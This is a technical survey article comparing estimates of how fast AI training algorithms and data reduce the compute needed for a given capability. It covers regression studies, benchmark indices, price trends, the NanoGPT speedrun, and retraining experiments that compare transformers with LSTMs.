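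A hypothetical example with two labs shows how the bias arises. Suppose that each doubling of effective compute raises a model's score by one point. Lab A's methods are twice as efficient as Lab B's, but Lab B uses four times the compute. Lab B gains two points from its compute and loses one to its weaker methods, so it scores one point higher. An analyst who sees only compute and scores concludes that quadrupling compute raises the score by one point, or half a point per doubling. A year later, both labs have quadrupled their compute and doubled the efficiency of their methods, so both scores have risen by three points. The analyst attributes one point to compute and two to better methods. At half a point per doubling, those two points imply four doublings, so the analyst reports a 16-fold gain in efficiency when the true gain was twofold.

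Now suppose that Lab B has four times the compute and methods that are twice as efficient. It scores three points higher, so the analyst credits compute with 1.5 points per doubling. The next year's three-point rise then appears to come from compute alone, and the analyst reports no progress in methods.

Both situations are plausible. A company with excellent engineers may also have the largest datasets, but a company with better methods may not need to spend as much to stay ahead. Whitfill simulated the problem using the dataset sizes and dates from the study by Ho and colleagues and a true rate of progress of 45% a year. The estimated rate was 16.5% a year when hidden quality and dataset size had a correlation of 0.5, and 93% when the correlation was −0.5. The size of these errors depends on how much labs differ in hidden quality, which Whitfill had to assume.

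Whitfill also suggests, much more tentatively, that the published rate may be about nine times too high. Experiments that hold the training recipe fixed give an exponent of about 0.37 for the effect of data, whereas Ho and colleagues estimated 0.04. The doubling time is proportional to this exponent, so with 0.37 and the same q, effective data would double every seven years instead of every nine months.

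That comparison is weak evidence for a ninefold error, as Whitfill acknowledges. The exponent of 0.37 describes how fast the loss approaches its floor, E, while the exponent of 0.04 comes from a formula without a floor. This difference may not explain the whole gap, because Ho and colleagues got similar exponents when they added a floor. They attribute the gap to the range of their data. About 80% of their models with known compute lie between 4 × 10^17 and 10^22 FLOP, where steep and shallow scaling laws are hard to tell apart. Still, Ho later called the objection potentially devastating to his estimate. A newer statistical estimate by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker was again threefold a year, with an interval from 2 to 40.

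### Benchmark scores instead of loss

Loss on Wikipedia text reflects pretraining but misses most of what post-training adds. Benchmarks capture more of it, but most become too easy within a year or two, which makes long comparisons difficult. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale with the formula

score = σ(s × (C − H))

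C is the model's capability, H is the benchmark's difficulty, s is the benchmark's slope, and σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Two models that were never run on the same benchmark can still be compared if results from other models link their benchmarks. The Epoch Capabilities Index uses the same method.

They then related capability to training compute, F:

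C = k × ln F + b

Here k measures how much capability additional compute provides, and b measures the quality of methods and data. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of e^(Δb/k). The estimate of k comes from three families of Meta's models (LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1). Each family contains four models trained with the same recipe at different sizes, so differences between labs cannot distort k in the way Whitfill describes. The average k was 0.168, and b rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable models. The central estimate is therefore that the compute needed falls by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

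The estimated rate, however, depends on which of the three families supplies k. It is 4 with k from LLaMA 2 and 20 with k from LLaMA 3.1, and the intervals across all three families run from 1 to 50. Because k is in the denominator of an exponent, a moderate error in k causes a large error in the rate. Ho, Denain and colleagues were suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 result but had no strong reason to exclude it. They also had to assume that the saving is the same at every size of run, since they had too little data to test this.

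A single capability score can also hide differences between subjects. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, analysed thousands of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. For each level of pretraining compute, they estimated the score that only the top 2% of models exceed. On four of six benchmarks, which test knowledge and reasoning, this threshold hardly moved between mid-2024 and early 2025. In competition mathematics it kept rising. A uniform sixfold yearly gain should have raised the threshold on all six. But the study could have missed a slow rise, because most of the periods it compared were only three months long, and one of its two measures counts how many new models exceed the old threshold, not by how much.

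### Catching up with existing models

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives the highest of these estimates and uses the simplest method. Aaron Scher wrote it for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that works on the risks of advanced AI. It estimates how fast the compute needed for an existing ability falls, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. Catch-up may be faster than progress at the frontier because later developers can train on the outputs of the first model to reach a level, copy its methods where these are known, and be sure that the goal is attainable.

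Scher combined Epoch AI's estimates of training compute with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. For each threshold on the index (5 points, 10 points and so on), he identified the models that reached it with less compute than any before them, and drew a line through their compute over time. The data run from March 2023 to September 2025. The median slope was a 16-fold reduction in compute per year, or a halving every 2.9 months. An average of the logarithmic slopes, weighted by his own judgment of their reliability, gave a 57-fold reduction per year, which he rounds to 60, or a halving every 2 months.

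The slopes vary widely between thresholds. Compute requirements fell 8.6-fold a year at 20 points, 210-fold at 25 and about 30,000-fold at 45. Only three models define the line at 10 points, and leaving one out can change the rate from 70-fold to 1.2-fold or to ten million-fold. At 45 points the line starts with xAI's Grok 3, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the same threshold about a week later with far less compute by Epoch AI's estimate. Scher points out that nobody developed a tenfold improvement in that week. GPT-4 is the first model in the dataset to pass 5, 10, 15 and 20 points, but smaller models without usable data had probably passed the lowest threshold earlier, so the lines for the lower thresholds may start too high and fall too steeply.

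Rohin Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind and a co-author of the *Rosetta Stone* study, first objected that a few inefficient models, mainly Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, produced the result. Scher removed them and still got a median of 16 and a weighted average of 44. Shah conceded this point but still doubted the method because its results range so widely. He also gave reasons to expect an overestimate. Developers increasingly tune their models for benchmarks, and some test questions leak into training data. Recent models also reason at length before answering, which raises their scores and the user's costs but not the measured training compute.

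Two models from the Chinese company Alibaba illustrate that last point. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and performed better with about one-eleventh of the training compute, equivalent to a 46-fold reduction per year. But the newer model wrote about 60 million tokens to complete the index's tests, while the older one wrote 8.5 million. Scher estimates that running the tests cost about $38 for the newer model and $3.40 for the older one. He considers such costs too small to matter for dangerous uses of AI. Shah's objection is stronger for work that people want done cheaply and often.

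Scher and Shah disagree more about the method than about the rate. Shah thinks threefold a year is too low for catch-up, and MIRI's overall estimate is 20-fold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200. Both made forecasts using DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp as the baseline, which scored 65.9 on the index in September 2025 after training on about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP. Scher predicted that by 29 September 2026 some model would reach 65 points with about 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP. Shah predicted about 3 × 10^23, a reduction of nearly 13-fold, although he expected this forecast to overstate catch-up progress as he defines it. Scher also expected the index's mix of benchmarks to change, which would make the forecasts harder to score.

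### Falling prices

Prices are a check that does not depend on estimates of training compute. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) calculated what it cost to run models on three benchmarks between April 2024 and November 2025. They multiplied the number of tokens each model used by the lowest price any provider charged, so models that reason at length got no unfair advantage. They estimated that, among models that offered the best value at their release, the cost of a given score fell 5- to 10-fold a year. The evidence is best for GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, with 93 models, compared with only 19 for SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark.

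Prices also fall because chips improve and sellers accept lower profits. To remove the effect of profits, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues looked only at open-weight models, which any company can host, so competition should keep prices close to costs. They then divided by the fall in hardware prices. The remaining decline was about threefold a year, which they attribute to better algorithms, broadly defined to include data and distillation. The rate varied with the level of performance. Before these adjustments, the cost of achieving scores in the highest range on GPQA Diamond fell 31-fold a year, compared with 1.7-fold for the lowest range.

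This threefold rate is for the compute needed to run a model, so it is not directly comparable with the rate Ho and colleagues found for training. A model with a third of the parameters would need a ninth of the training compute if developers also cut the training tokens to a third. But developers often use far more text than that, as Meta did for its smaller Llama 3 models. A threefold reduction in the compute needed to run a model could therefore come with a much larger reduction in training compute, or with none.

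### Does the agreement near threefold mean anything?

The threefold gain from prices is close to the gain implied by the eight-month halving time, and to the guess of about fourfold a year that Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, published in 2025. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Steven Byrnes argues that the agreement is a coincidence, because the figures describe different things.

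He argues that the eight-month figure largely reflects old inventions whose value grew as training runs became larger. Suppose researchers adopt the transformer and then change only the amount of compute. If the transformer's advantage over older designs is ten times as large in the biggest runs as in the early ones, the fit may attribute the increase to a further tenfold improvement in methods, even though the methods stayed the same. One reader replied that the dataset contains models of many sizes from each year after 2018, which should in principle allow the fit to separate the effects of size and date, but the two are so strongly correlated in the data that it may not. Ho himself now accepts that dependence on size could account for much of the measured gain.

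Byrnes attributes the fall in prices mostly to distillation, in which small models are trained on the outputs of the best models and so improve as those models do. He suspects that Amodei's figure counts some gains twice. For example, when a company buys more chips, communication delays may cut the usable share of their capacity from 60% to 40%. If its engineers bring that share back to 60%, their work is valuable, but an outside observer sees only more chips at the same efficiency. Counting both a 1.5-fold improvement in methods and the full increase in chips would count part of the gain twice. Byrnes is speculating about what Amodei meant, and he has never trained a language model and says he is not an expert.

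Byrnes's best evidence is a comparison of the cost of training two models. In 2019, OpenAI spent about $43,000 to train GPT-2. Andrej Karpathy's nanochat, a small open project, can now train a model that matches GPT-2's score on a set of knowledge and reasoning tasks for $73. That is a 600-fold saving in seven years, or about 2.5-fold a year. Byrnes guesses that it breaks down into a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning algorithms, 2.5 from software tuned to the chips and 8 from better data. By these guesses, the gain is 1.9-fold a year without hardware, and 1.4-fold without hardware or data. The same pair of models can therefore give quite different rates of "algorithmic progress", depending on what the term includes.

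The agreement near threefold therefore adds little confidence in any of the three figures. The true rate could still be high. Ho compares GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b, an open model that OpenAI released in 2025 and trained with about the same compute. The newer model does much better on MMLU, which implies a gain of 2- to 5-fold a year. For all of training, including post-training, his best guess in Epoch AI's newsletter is about 10-fold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. That estimate makes him uneasy because it implies a nearly million-fold gain between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, which are almost six years apart, and their designs do not look different enough to explain it. He suspects that better data accounts for much of the gain.

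The table gives every rate as a yearly factor. The intervals are not comparable because some show statistical error, some show the spread between methods or score ranges, and one reflects a personal judgment.

| Estimate | Held fixed | Data | Years | Yearly factor | Interval or range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Performance in image classification | Published image classifiers | Up to 2022 | 2.5 | 1.8–6 (80%) |
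| Ho and colleagues | Loss on standard texts | 231 language models, before the limit of three per paper | 2012–2023 | 2.7 | 1.8–6.3 (95%); 1.5–64 (90%) in the NeurIPS version |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Combined benchmark capability | 179 models; effect of compute from 12 Llama models | Up to 2025 | 6 | 1–50 across model families |
| Scher | Thresholds on a ten-benchmark index | Up to 80 models per threshold | 2023–2025 | 16 (median); 57 (weighted) | 2–200 (80%, judgment, around 20) |
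| Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues | Benchmark score; measures the cost of running a model | Up to 93 models per benchmark | April 2024–November 2025 | About 3, after adjustments | 1.7–31 across score ranges, before adjustments |

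## Measuring the rate by retraining old and new recipes

Researchers can also measure the rate directly by training one model with an old recipe and another with a new one. They set a target, such as a given accuracy or loss, and compare how much compute each model needs to reach it. The ratio of the two amounts is the compute-equivalent gain.

Retraining controls for several things that a regression on published models cannot. The experimenters choose the compute for each run, so labs' own spending decisions cannot distort the result in the way Whitfill describes. They can use the same text, chips and test for both recipes, or change only the text. They can also repeat a run with different random starting values (seeds) to see how much of a difference is luck. But every run costs money, so the runs are usually small, and the experimenters have to decide which recipe represents a given year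 and how carefully to tune it.

### Image classifiers from 2012 to 2019

In an early example, *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) compared image classifiers with AlexNet, the 2012 network that set off the wave of interest in neural networks. Their copy of AlexNet put the right label among its five best guesses for 79.1% of ImageNet photographs. They then trained later designs, mostly with public code and its suggested settings, and noted when each one reached that accuracy.

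AlexNet needed 90 passes through the training photographs, at 0.77 billion operations per image. EfficientNet-b0, from 2019, needed 4 passes at 0.39 billion, according to figures from its developers. The number of photographs is the same, so the gain is

(90 × 0.77) / (4 × 0.39) = 44

Over seven years, the compute needed halved about every 16 months, or fell by a factor of 1.7 a year. Most of the reduction came from needing fewer passes over the data (a factor of 22), and the rest from using less compute per image (a factor of 2).

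The result is fairly sensitive to how the old model was trained. AlexNet had reached 78.8% after 62 passes, and if its developers had stopped there, the gain would have been 30-fold. The settings for the newer models matter too. When Hernandez and Brown lowered the learning rate smoothly instead of in steps, the measured gains often rose two- to fourfold, although the models' final accuracy hardly changed. A later design also isn't always more efficient at reaching an older target. VGG-11 ended up more accurate than AlexNet but needed 38% more compute to match it.

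The rate varied by task. For English–French translation, Hernandez and Brown estimated from published figures that the transformer needed 61 times less compute than a model from three years earlier, so the compute required halved about every six months. They also expected the figure of 44 to understate progress in image classification, because it leaves out the compute that pre-2012 methods would have needed to match AlexNet.

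### A contest to train a small GPT-2

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, provides a detailed record of this kind for language models. Jordan, Bernstein and colleagues (2024) run it in an open code repository, *Modded-NanoGPT*. The target is a loss of 3.28 on held-out text from FineWeb, a filtered collection of web pages. At that loss, a model typically assigns the right token a probability of about 4%. In May 2024, Andrej Karpathy's reproduction of the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, took 45 minutes to reach that loss on eight Nvidia H100 chips. Contestants use the same chips and the same stream of training text but may change almost anything else. If they change the learning method, they must submit enough runs to show that the average loss meets the target.

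METR (2026), an organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, counted 77 records by 36 contributors up to March 2026, when the record was 1.43 minutes. In May, djdumpling (2026) reported 81.2 seconds in *modded nanoGPT WR*. In June, Recursive's *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* (2026) announced a new best result from a system that proposes, runs and checks its own experiments. According to a post by Wang (2026), the system cut the time from 79.7 to 77.34 seconds, which would make the total speedup about 35-fold.

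The largest single steps all came in 2024:

| Change | Date | Minutes before | Minutes after | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned learning rate, rotary position encoding | June | 45 | 31.4 | 1.43× |
| Muon optimizer | October | 31.4 | 24.9 | 1.26× |
| Padded embeddings, ReLU², zero initialization, QK-norm | October | 22.3 | 15.2 | 1.47× |
| Extra skip connections, momentum warmup, cap on output scores | November | 10.8 | 8.2 | 1.32× |
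| FlexAttention with a much longer window | November | 7.2 | 5.03 | 1.43× |

ReLU² sets negative values inside the network to zero and squares the rest. QK-norm rescales vectors before attention compares them, and skip connections carry values past intermediate layers. FlexAttention is a ready-made software tool for computing attention. Together the five steps speed up training by a factor of 5, and dozens of smaller changes account for the rest of the speedup. METR sorted the records with help from Anthropic's Claude and judged that shallow and moderate changes, such as new software versions and adjusted settings, produced about 21-fold of the 31-fold speedup by March 2026.

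The first 20 records cut the time to three minutes in under eight months, but that pace doesn't measure how fast the field progressed, because the starting code resembled a 2019 recipe and contestants were mostly applying methods that others had already published. By METR's count, only one of those 20 records, the one that introduced Muon, had a core idea that came from the contest, compared with a third of later records. The time then stayed near three minutes until July 2025, according to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*.

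In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (2026), Hans Gundlach, who was also first author on *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, therefore spreads the contest's gains over the whole period from 2019 to 2026. The result is a 1.61-fold gain in FLOP efficiency a year, well below the threefold rate from published models, but the contest leaves out any gain from better data.

### Fewer tokens and faster code

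Training time can fall because the model learns from less text or because the chips process the text faster. Karpathy's version used 10 billion tokens. By February 2025, according to *Modded-NanoGPT*, the record run took 3 minutes and used 0.73 billion tokens. The time had fallen 15-fold and the number of tokens 13.7-fold, so the time per token had fallen by less than a tenth. Gundlach used AI tools to estimate the FLOP of each record and found something similar for the contest as a whole. Improvements other than reducing the number of operations made training only about 1.1 times faster.

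Faster code probably mattered more before the contest began, because Karpathy's code already included FlashAttention and other optimizations. Gundlach compares the $43,000 to $50,000 that OpenAI spent on the largest GPT-2 in 2019 with the $672 that Karpathy spent reproducing it in 2024. Cheaper hardware explains a factor of about 10, and fewer operations explain a factor of about 3. That leaves a factor of roughly 2.25 for better use of the chips, but some of the inputs to this estimate could be wrong by a factor of four.

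Whitfill's estimate for the period since 2019, as METR reports it, implies a much larger gain from faster execution. He puts the total speedup on fixed hardware at 707-fold, including gains from lower-precision arithmetic and FlashAttention. If FLOP efficiency rose 1.7-fold a year for seven years, or about 41-fold, faster execution would account for the remaining factor of 17. Whitfill and Gundlach nearly agree on the yearly gain in FLOP efficiency, so they disagree mainly about speedups that a FLOP count does not include.

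### What tuning to one target does to the result

Contestants optimize for one loss, on one kind of text, at one model size, and some of their gains help only in that setting. Several record runs give the model more of the preceding text during the final test, which the rules allow. This lowers the measured loss without making training more efficient. The measured time also excludes software compilation, which takes about seven minutes on the first run, more than five times as long as the record training time.

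The contest's gains have held up fairly well in somewhat larger models. When Jordan adapted the code to a 350-million-parameter model in January 2025, the time to reach that model's own target fell from 5.8 hours to 29.3 minutes, a 12-fold speedup, compared with 15-fold for the small model at the time. With 1.5 billion parameters, the October 2024 version matched GPT-2 on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings for short passages, for $233 instead of $576. That 2.5-fold saving is less than the small model's speedup, which was already at least 3.4-fold. However, the first figure measures the cost of reaching a benchmark score and the second the time to reach a loss. Jordan and colleagues concede that some of the tricks, such as capping the output scores, are unlikely to work at larger scale, but Muon has been used to train Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, which are vastly larger.

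Some of the changes also improve benchmark scores. In a note that Willison (2026) reproduces, Karpathy writes that many of the improvements in nanochat came from the contest. He compares nanochat with GPT-2 using CORE, a combined score over 22 evaluations from the DataComp-LM paper. The contest's gains therefore can't all come from fitting one loss target. But the records understate the effort behind them because they omit failures. djdumpling and two classmates ran dozens of failed experiments before they found a change that saved 0.6 seconds.

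### Seven model recipes and seven datasets

In September 2026, two researchers published an experiment that varied the data as well as the model. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one openly published model recipe and one open dataset. The oldest pair was GPT-2's recipe and OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The newest pair was OLMo-2's recipe and UltraFineWeb, a much larger and more heavily filtered dataset. They also trained the old recipe on new text and the new recipe on old text, so that they could measure the gain from better recipes separately from the gain from better data.

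The experimenters used five compute budgets, from 10^17 to 10^19 FLOP, each about 3.16 times the one before. At each budget they tried several model sizes and used held-out loss to find the best balance of parameters and tokens for each combination. Every model had the same tokenizer and a context window of 2,048 tokens. They could not test every setting for every run, so they concentrated on the peak learning rate. For most recipes they tested several values on a few combinations of model size and dataset size and fitted a formula to the results. For OLMo-2 they used its developers' rules.

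The experimenters compared models by their score on OLMES, a set of ten relatively easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice, because loss on a fixed text would have favoured whichever dataset most resembled that text. They trained models with at least three random seeds for each point on the curves that relate score to compute. They could use only one seed per combination for the full grid of 49 combinations at 3.16 × 10^18 FLOP.

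The gain is the compute budget given to the older recipe or dataset, divided by the smallest budget at which the newer one reached the same score. At 10^19 FLOP, the gain from 2019 to 2025 was 12.0-fold for data and 3.7-fold for model recipes. The newest data therefore cut the required compute to about 8 × 10^17 FLOP, and the newest recipe cut it to about 2.7 × 10^18 FLOP. If the two gains multiplied, the total would be 44-fold in six years, or 1.9-fold a year.

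| Change from 2019 to 2025 | Gain over six years | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Data alone | 12.0 | 1.51 (1.45–1.57) |
| Model recipe alone | 3.7 | 1.24 (1.19–1.29) |
| Both, if the gains multiply | 44 | 1.9 |
| Both, measured together | about 15 | 1.57 (1.49–1.65) |

The measured joint gain was much smaller, at 1.57-fold a year, which compounds to about 15-fold. This is compatible with the experimenters' finding that data and recipes act almost independently. A simple model that gives each dataset and each recipe a fixed number of points explains 88% of the variation in the grid's scores, but adding points is equivalent to multiplying compute only if every doubling of compute raises the score by the same amount, whatever the recipe and data. The joint figure is the better estimate of the total because it doesn't depend on that assumption.

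### How far the small runs can be trusted

The largest budget in the experiment is about 30,000 times smaller than GPT-3's training compute. The experimenters expect better data to matter less in large models. Junk text takes up capacity that a small model needs for useful text, while a large model can absorb more of it. Heavy filtering also leaves less text, and developers now train some models on up to 100 times the compute-optimal amount of text. With a small dataset, they would have to repeat the same text dozens of times, which works worse than using a larger dataset of lower average quality.

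The estimate for model changes probably has the opposite bias. Many changes since 2019 were meant to keep large runs stable, handle long texts or make finished models cheaper to run, and short runs of small models show little or none of that benefit. Some model changes also save more compute as training runs grow.

The choice of benchmarks also matters. Models trained on the Pile, a dataset that includes scientific papers, computer code, legal opinions and patents, scored much lower than models trained on the older OpenWebText. This is unsurprising on a test made up mostly of multiple-choice questions in ordinary English, and it doesn't mean the Pile would be worse for a model that has to write code. Similarly, the GPT-NeoX recipe scored below GPT-2's at 10^19 FLOP, although it had the lower loss on one of the datasets. The published error ranges don't account for the choice of benchmarks,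 or for the chance that a better learning rate would have changed the ranking.

The choice of recipe may matter even more. By the 6ND formula, Karpathy's 45-minute run used about 7 × 10^18 FLOP, close to the largest budget in this experiment. Contestants have improved on that run roughly thirtyfold without changing the data, but replacing GPT-2's recipe with OLMo-2's gave only a 3.7-fold improvement. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the first is based on loss at a fixed model size and the second on benchmark scores at the best size. Still, OLMo-2's developers were not trying to train a tiny model as fast as possible. If the experimenters had used a recipe tuned for small runs to represent 2025, they might have found a larger gain from methods than from data.

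### Is "algorithmic progress" mostly data?

Beren, a blogger with experience in the field, argued before this experiment that much of what forecasters call algorithmic progress is progress in data. The main example is Qwen3, a 2025 model from Alibaba, which has almost the same architecture and training setup as Meta's Llama 2 from 2023 but performs far better. Beren attributes nearly all of the difference to a larger dataset with many more examples of mathematics, code and test-like questions. On this view, Qwen3's training data prepared it for the tests, and Llama 2 might still do better on subjects they don't cover, such as obscure forum posts from 2008. Beren also points to labs' spending on expert-written examples. Two data-labelling companies, Scale AI and Surge AI, each had revenue of around $1 billion.

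Beren proposed settling the question by training old and new recipes on old and new data with the same compute, and expected the datasets to account for more of the improvement. In the 2026 experiment they did, by a factor of about three. But the experimenters reject the conclusion that model research mattered little, because they think its main achievement was to make much larger training runs possible. Without stable training and efficient attention, a developer with 10^25 FLOP to spend could not have produced a working model, however good the text. A comparison at equal and very small compute therefore doesn't measure most of what those inventions were for. This is the best reply to Beren, but experiments at 10^19 FLOP can neither confirm nor refute it, so the split between data and methods at the frontier remains unknown.

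Gundlach instead attributes much of the apparent gain from data to learning how to use it. Karpathy matched the largest GPT-2 on HellaSwag with fewer than 30 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, a collection filtered for educational text, whereas OpenAI had used perhaps 100 billion tokens. But OpenAI had repeated a small dataset many times and probably chose a poor balance between model size and data. Gundlach guesses that better text was worth only a 2- to 4-fold gain at a fixed dataset size. This explanation does not easily account for the 12-fold gain in the 2026 experiment. At 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 10^19 FLOP uses about 6 billion tokens, fewer than OpenWebText contains, so even the oldest dataset was large enough to avoid repetition. The content of the newer text must have made most of the difference, though part of its advantage may come from resembling the benchmarks more closely.

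The argument for data is weaker when the measure is loss. Ho and colleagues extrapolated a total gain of 22,000-fold for 2012 to 2023. Gundlach and colleagues attributed 6,930-fold of that to specific methods, which leaves a factor of about 3 for everything else. In a discussion of Beren's argument, one of Gundlach's coauthors warned against treating this remainder as the contribution of data, and added that their measure doesn't capture performance on practical tasks or gains from methods such as instruction tuning. Beren's claim is about benchmark performance, so it and Gundlach's result could both be right. The *Modded-NanoGPT* contest also shows that better methods can still bring large gains when the data is held fixed. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes makes a rougher guess that better learning algorithms, apart from the transformer itself, have brought perhaps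 a tenfold gain since 2018.

The source of the saving affects how long it can continue, though it makes no difference to a forecast of how much compute a given ability will require next year. Most of the datasets in the 2026 experiment are selections from the same Common Crawl archive, and developers can improve a fixed collection only to a limited extent by filtering it. Further gains from data would have to come increasingly from new text, such as examples written by experts or by other models, which the experiment did not test.

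## Why the gains depend on the size of the training run

In small retraining experiments, methods and data together improved efficiency by less than twofold a year, compared with the nearly threefold rate that Ho and colleagues estimated from published models. To explain the gap, Gundlach and colleagues tested the period's main inventions one at a time, then in combination, then at several sizes of run. Most of the inventions saved a modest amount of compute at every size, but the switch from LSTMs to transformers saved more as the runs grew.

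An LSTM, or long short-term memory network, is a recurrent network that reads text one token at a time and carries information forward in a fixed-size memory, whereas a transformer can directly access every earlier token in its window. LSTMs were the standard design for language models until the transformer appeared in 2017.

When the gain f(C) rises with training compute, a small experiment measures only the lowest point on the curve, and the rest must be measured in larger runs or extrapolated. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated, and their total is sensitive to how they did it. A later revision of their work, first published in November 2025, roughly halved the total.

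### Small gains from single components

An ablation is an experiment that removes or replaces one part of a system to see how much worse the system becomes. Gundlach and colleagues swapped older components into a modern transformer of 3.6 million parameters and trained each version on C4, a public collection of web text. They compared how much compute each version needed to get to a loss of 5.3, the lowest loss that all versions could reach. Language models at that loss are very poor, typically giving the right token a probability of about 0.5%.

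| Older component | Newer component | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Normalization after each block | Normalization before each block | 1.87 |
| Plain gradient descent (SGD) | AdamW | 1.67 (1.87 in the first version) |
| Fixed wave-like position vectors | Rotary position encoding | 1.44 |
| GeLU | SwiGLU | 1.17 |
| LayerNorm | RMSNorm | 1.09 |
| Older learning-rate schedules | Cosine schedule | Under 1.05 |

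Most of these gains are smaller than each component's inventors claimed. Later papers that used the components only as baselines also found smaller gains than the inventors did.

The gains do not multiply either. Gundlach and colleagues built a "Retro Transformer", close to the 2017 original, by reverting the position encoding, activation function, normalization and learning-rate schedule all at once. The separate gains predict a difference of 1.44 × 1.17 × 1.87 × 1.09, or 3.43. In the first version of the work the measured difference was only 1.33, or 2.7 when they read it off individual training curves instead of fitted lines. The comparison with an LSTM shows the same shortfall. In the revised version, multiplying the separate gains predicts that a modern transformer is 21.7 times as efficient as an LSTM, but the measured figure is 7.9. (The first version had 16.66 and 6.28.)

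The proposed explanation is that an old component can work worse in a modern design than in its original one, because the other parts no longer suit it. Adam, for example, helps transformers, but most of the best LSTMs used other optimizers. Removing components one at a time therefore exaggerates what each contributed. Histories of progress that multiply the gains reported in separate papers may overstate the total for the same reason.

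Published estimates for the untested improvements are a factor of 2 for mixture-of-experts layers, 3 for better datasets and 1.6 for better tokenizers. Multiplied by 7.9, these come to 76, which is still nearly 300 times smaller than Ho and colleagues' estimate.

### The transformer's growing advantage

For the next experiment, Gundlach and colleagues trained both designs at eight widths, using 40 tokens per parameter. The transformers had 1.6 to 29 million parameters and the LSTMs 1.6 to 11.2 million. For a fair comparison, they put the same effort into tuning the learning rate for each design. They took most of the LSTM's settings from a careful 2017 study, but left out dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network to stop it from memorizing its training text. On a large body of text, dropout raised the LSTM's loss from 5.9 to 6.5.

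At a loss of 5.3, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern transformer, and at a lower target loss it needed 29 times as much. In the first version, these figures were 6.28 at a loss of 5.3 and 26 at a loss of 4.4. The modern and Retro transformers improved with compute at nearly the same rate, and so did transformers trained with AdamW and those trained with SGD. So within the range of these runs, the later changes to the transformer saved a roughly constant proportion of compute.

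A scaling law shows why the LSTM falls further behind. Suppose the loss above its floor shrinks with compute C as

LSTM: a × C^(−p)

transformer: b × C^(−q)

where a and b are constants. If p and q are equal, the ratio between the amounts of compute that the two designs need for the same loss is constant. If q is larger, the ratio grows in proportion to

C^(q/p − 1)

where C is now the transformer's compute. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the advantage of modern transformers over LSTMs grows by 63% a year at the frontier, where compute grows 4.2-fold a year. This implies an exponent of about 0.34, since 4.2^0.34 is 1.63. Each tenfold increase in compute therefore raises the advantage about 2.2-fold, even if nobody improves the transformer at all.

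### Rebuilding the gain up to 2023

To compare their results with the 22,000-fold estimate, Gundlach and colleagues extended the fitted curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which they take as the compute of a frontier model in 2023. This figure comes from the trend among notable models, not the largest ones, and OpenAI had already used about 24 times as much to train GPT-3 in 2020.

| Change | Revised version | First version |
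|---|---|---|
| LSTM to an early transformer | 352 | 725 |
| Better balance between parameters and data | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| Changes with a constant gain | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Total | About 3,360 | About 6,930 |
| Yearly factor, 2012–2023 | 2.1 | 2.2 |
| Factor missing from 22,000 | 6.5 | 3.2 |

The early transformer in the first row is the Retro Transformer, adjusted to account for developers training on too little text when they followed the advice of Kaplan and colleagues. The second row is the gain from correcting that advice, and this gain also depends on the size of the run. The third row combines the small gain from later components with the assumed factor of 2 for mixture-of-experts layers. The abstract that Gundlach and colleagues gave ICML, a machine-learning conference, still has the older total of 6,930.

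The total is about 44 times the small-scale tally of 76, even though it leaves out data and tokenizers. Almost all of the increase comes from extending one curve. If that curve is right, a good deal of the progress attributed to a stream of new inventions in the statistical estimate came from growth in compute, as Byrnes had suspected.

### The gap that remains

Improvements that the reconstruction omits could account for the missing factor of 6.5. Better datasets and tokenizers would together contribute a factor of 4.8 on the estimates above, and many small inventions could contribute the rest. But both estimates come from other people's experiments, and Gundlach and colleagues considered the tokenizer figure too uncertain to include in their total.

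The two totals may also be consistent with each other. Ho and colleagues gave a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months for the halving time. A 3,360-fold gain between 2014 and 2023 corresponds to a halving time of about nine months, near the middle of that range. The totals differ by a factor of 6.5 only because a small difference in the yearly rate compounds over nine years.

The choice of starting year also matters. Ho and colleagues calculated the 22,000-fold gain for 2014 to 2023, because the earliest model in their data with known training compute dates from 2014. Gundlach and colleagues describe it as the gain from 2012 to 2023. Starting in 2014 need not change the reconstructed total, since LSTMs existed in both years, but it raises that total's yearly factor from 2.1 to 2.5. The yearly factor for the 22,000-fold gain over the same nine years is 3.0. If both estimates start in 2012 instead,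 extending the 22,000-fold gain to eleven years with an eight-month halving time gives about 93,000-fold, and the missing factor becomes 28.

Selection bias might also explain the gap, though Whitfill's first-pass correction is far too large. His factor of nine applies to the logarithmic rate of progress, not the total, so it would reduce the 22,000-fold gain to about threefold, which is less than the transformer's advantage in the smallest runs. Lowering the published rate by about a fifth would be enough to close the gap.

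### Progress relative to which design?

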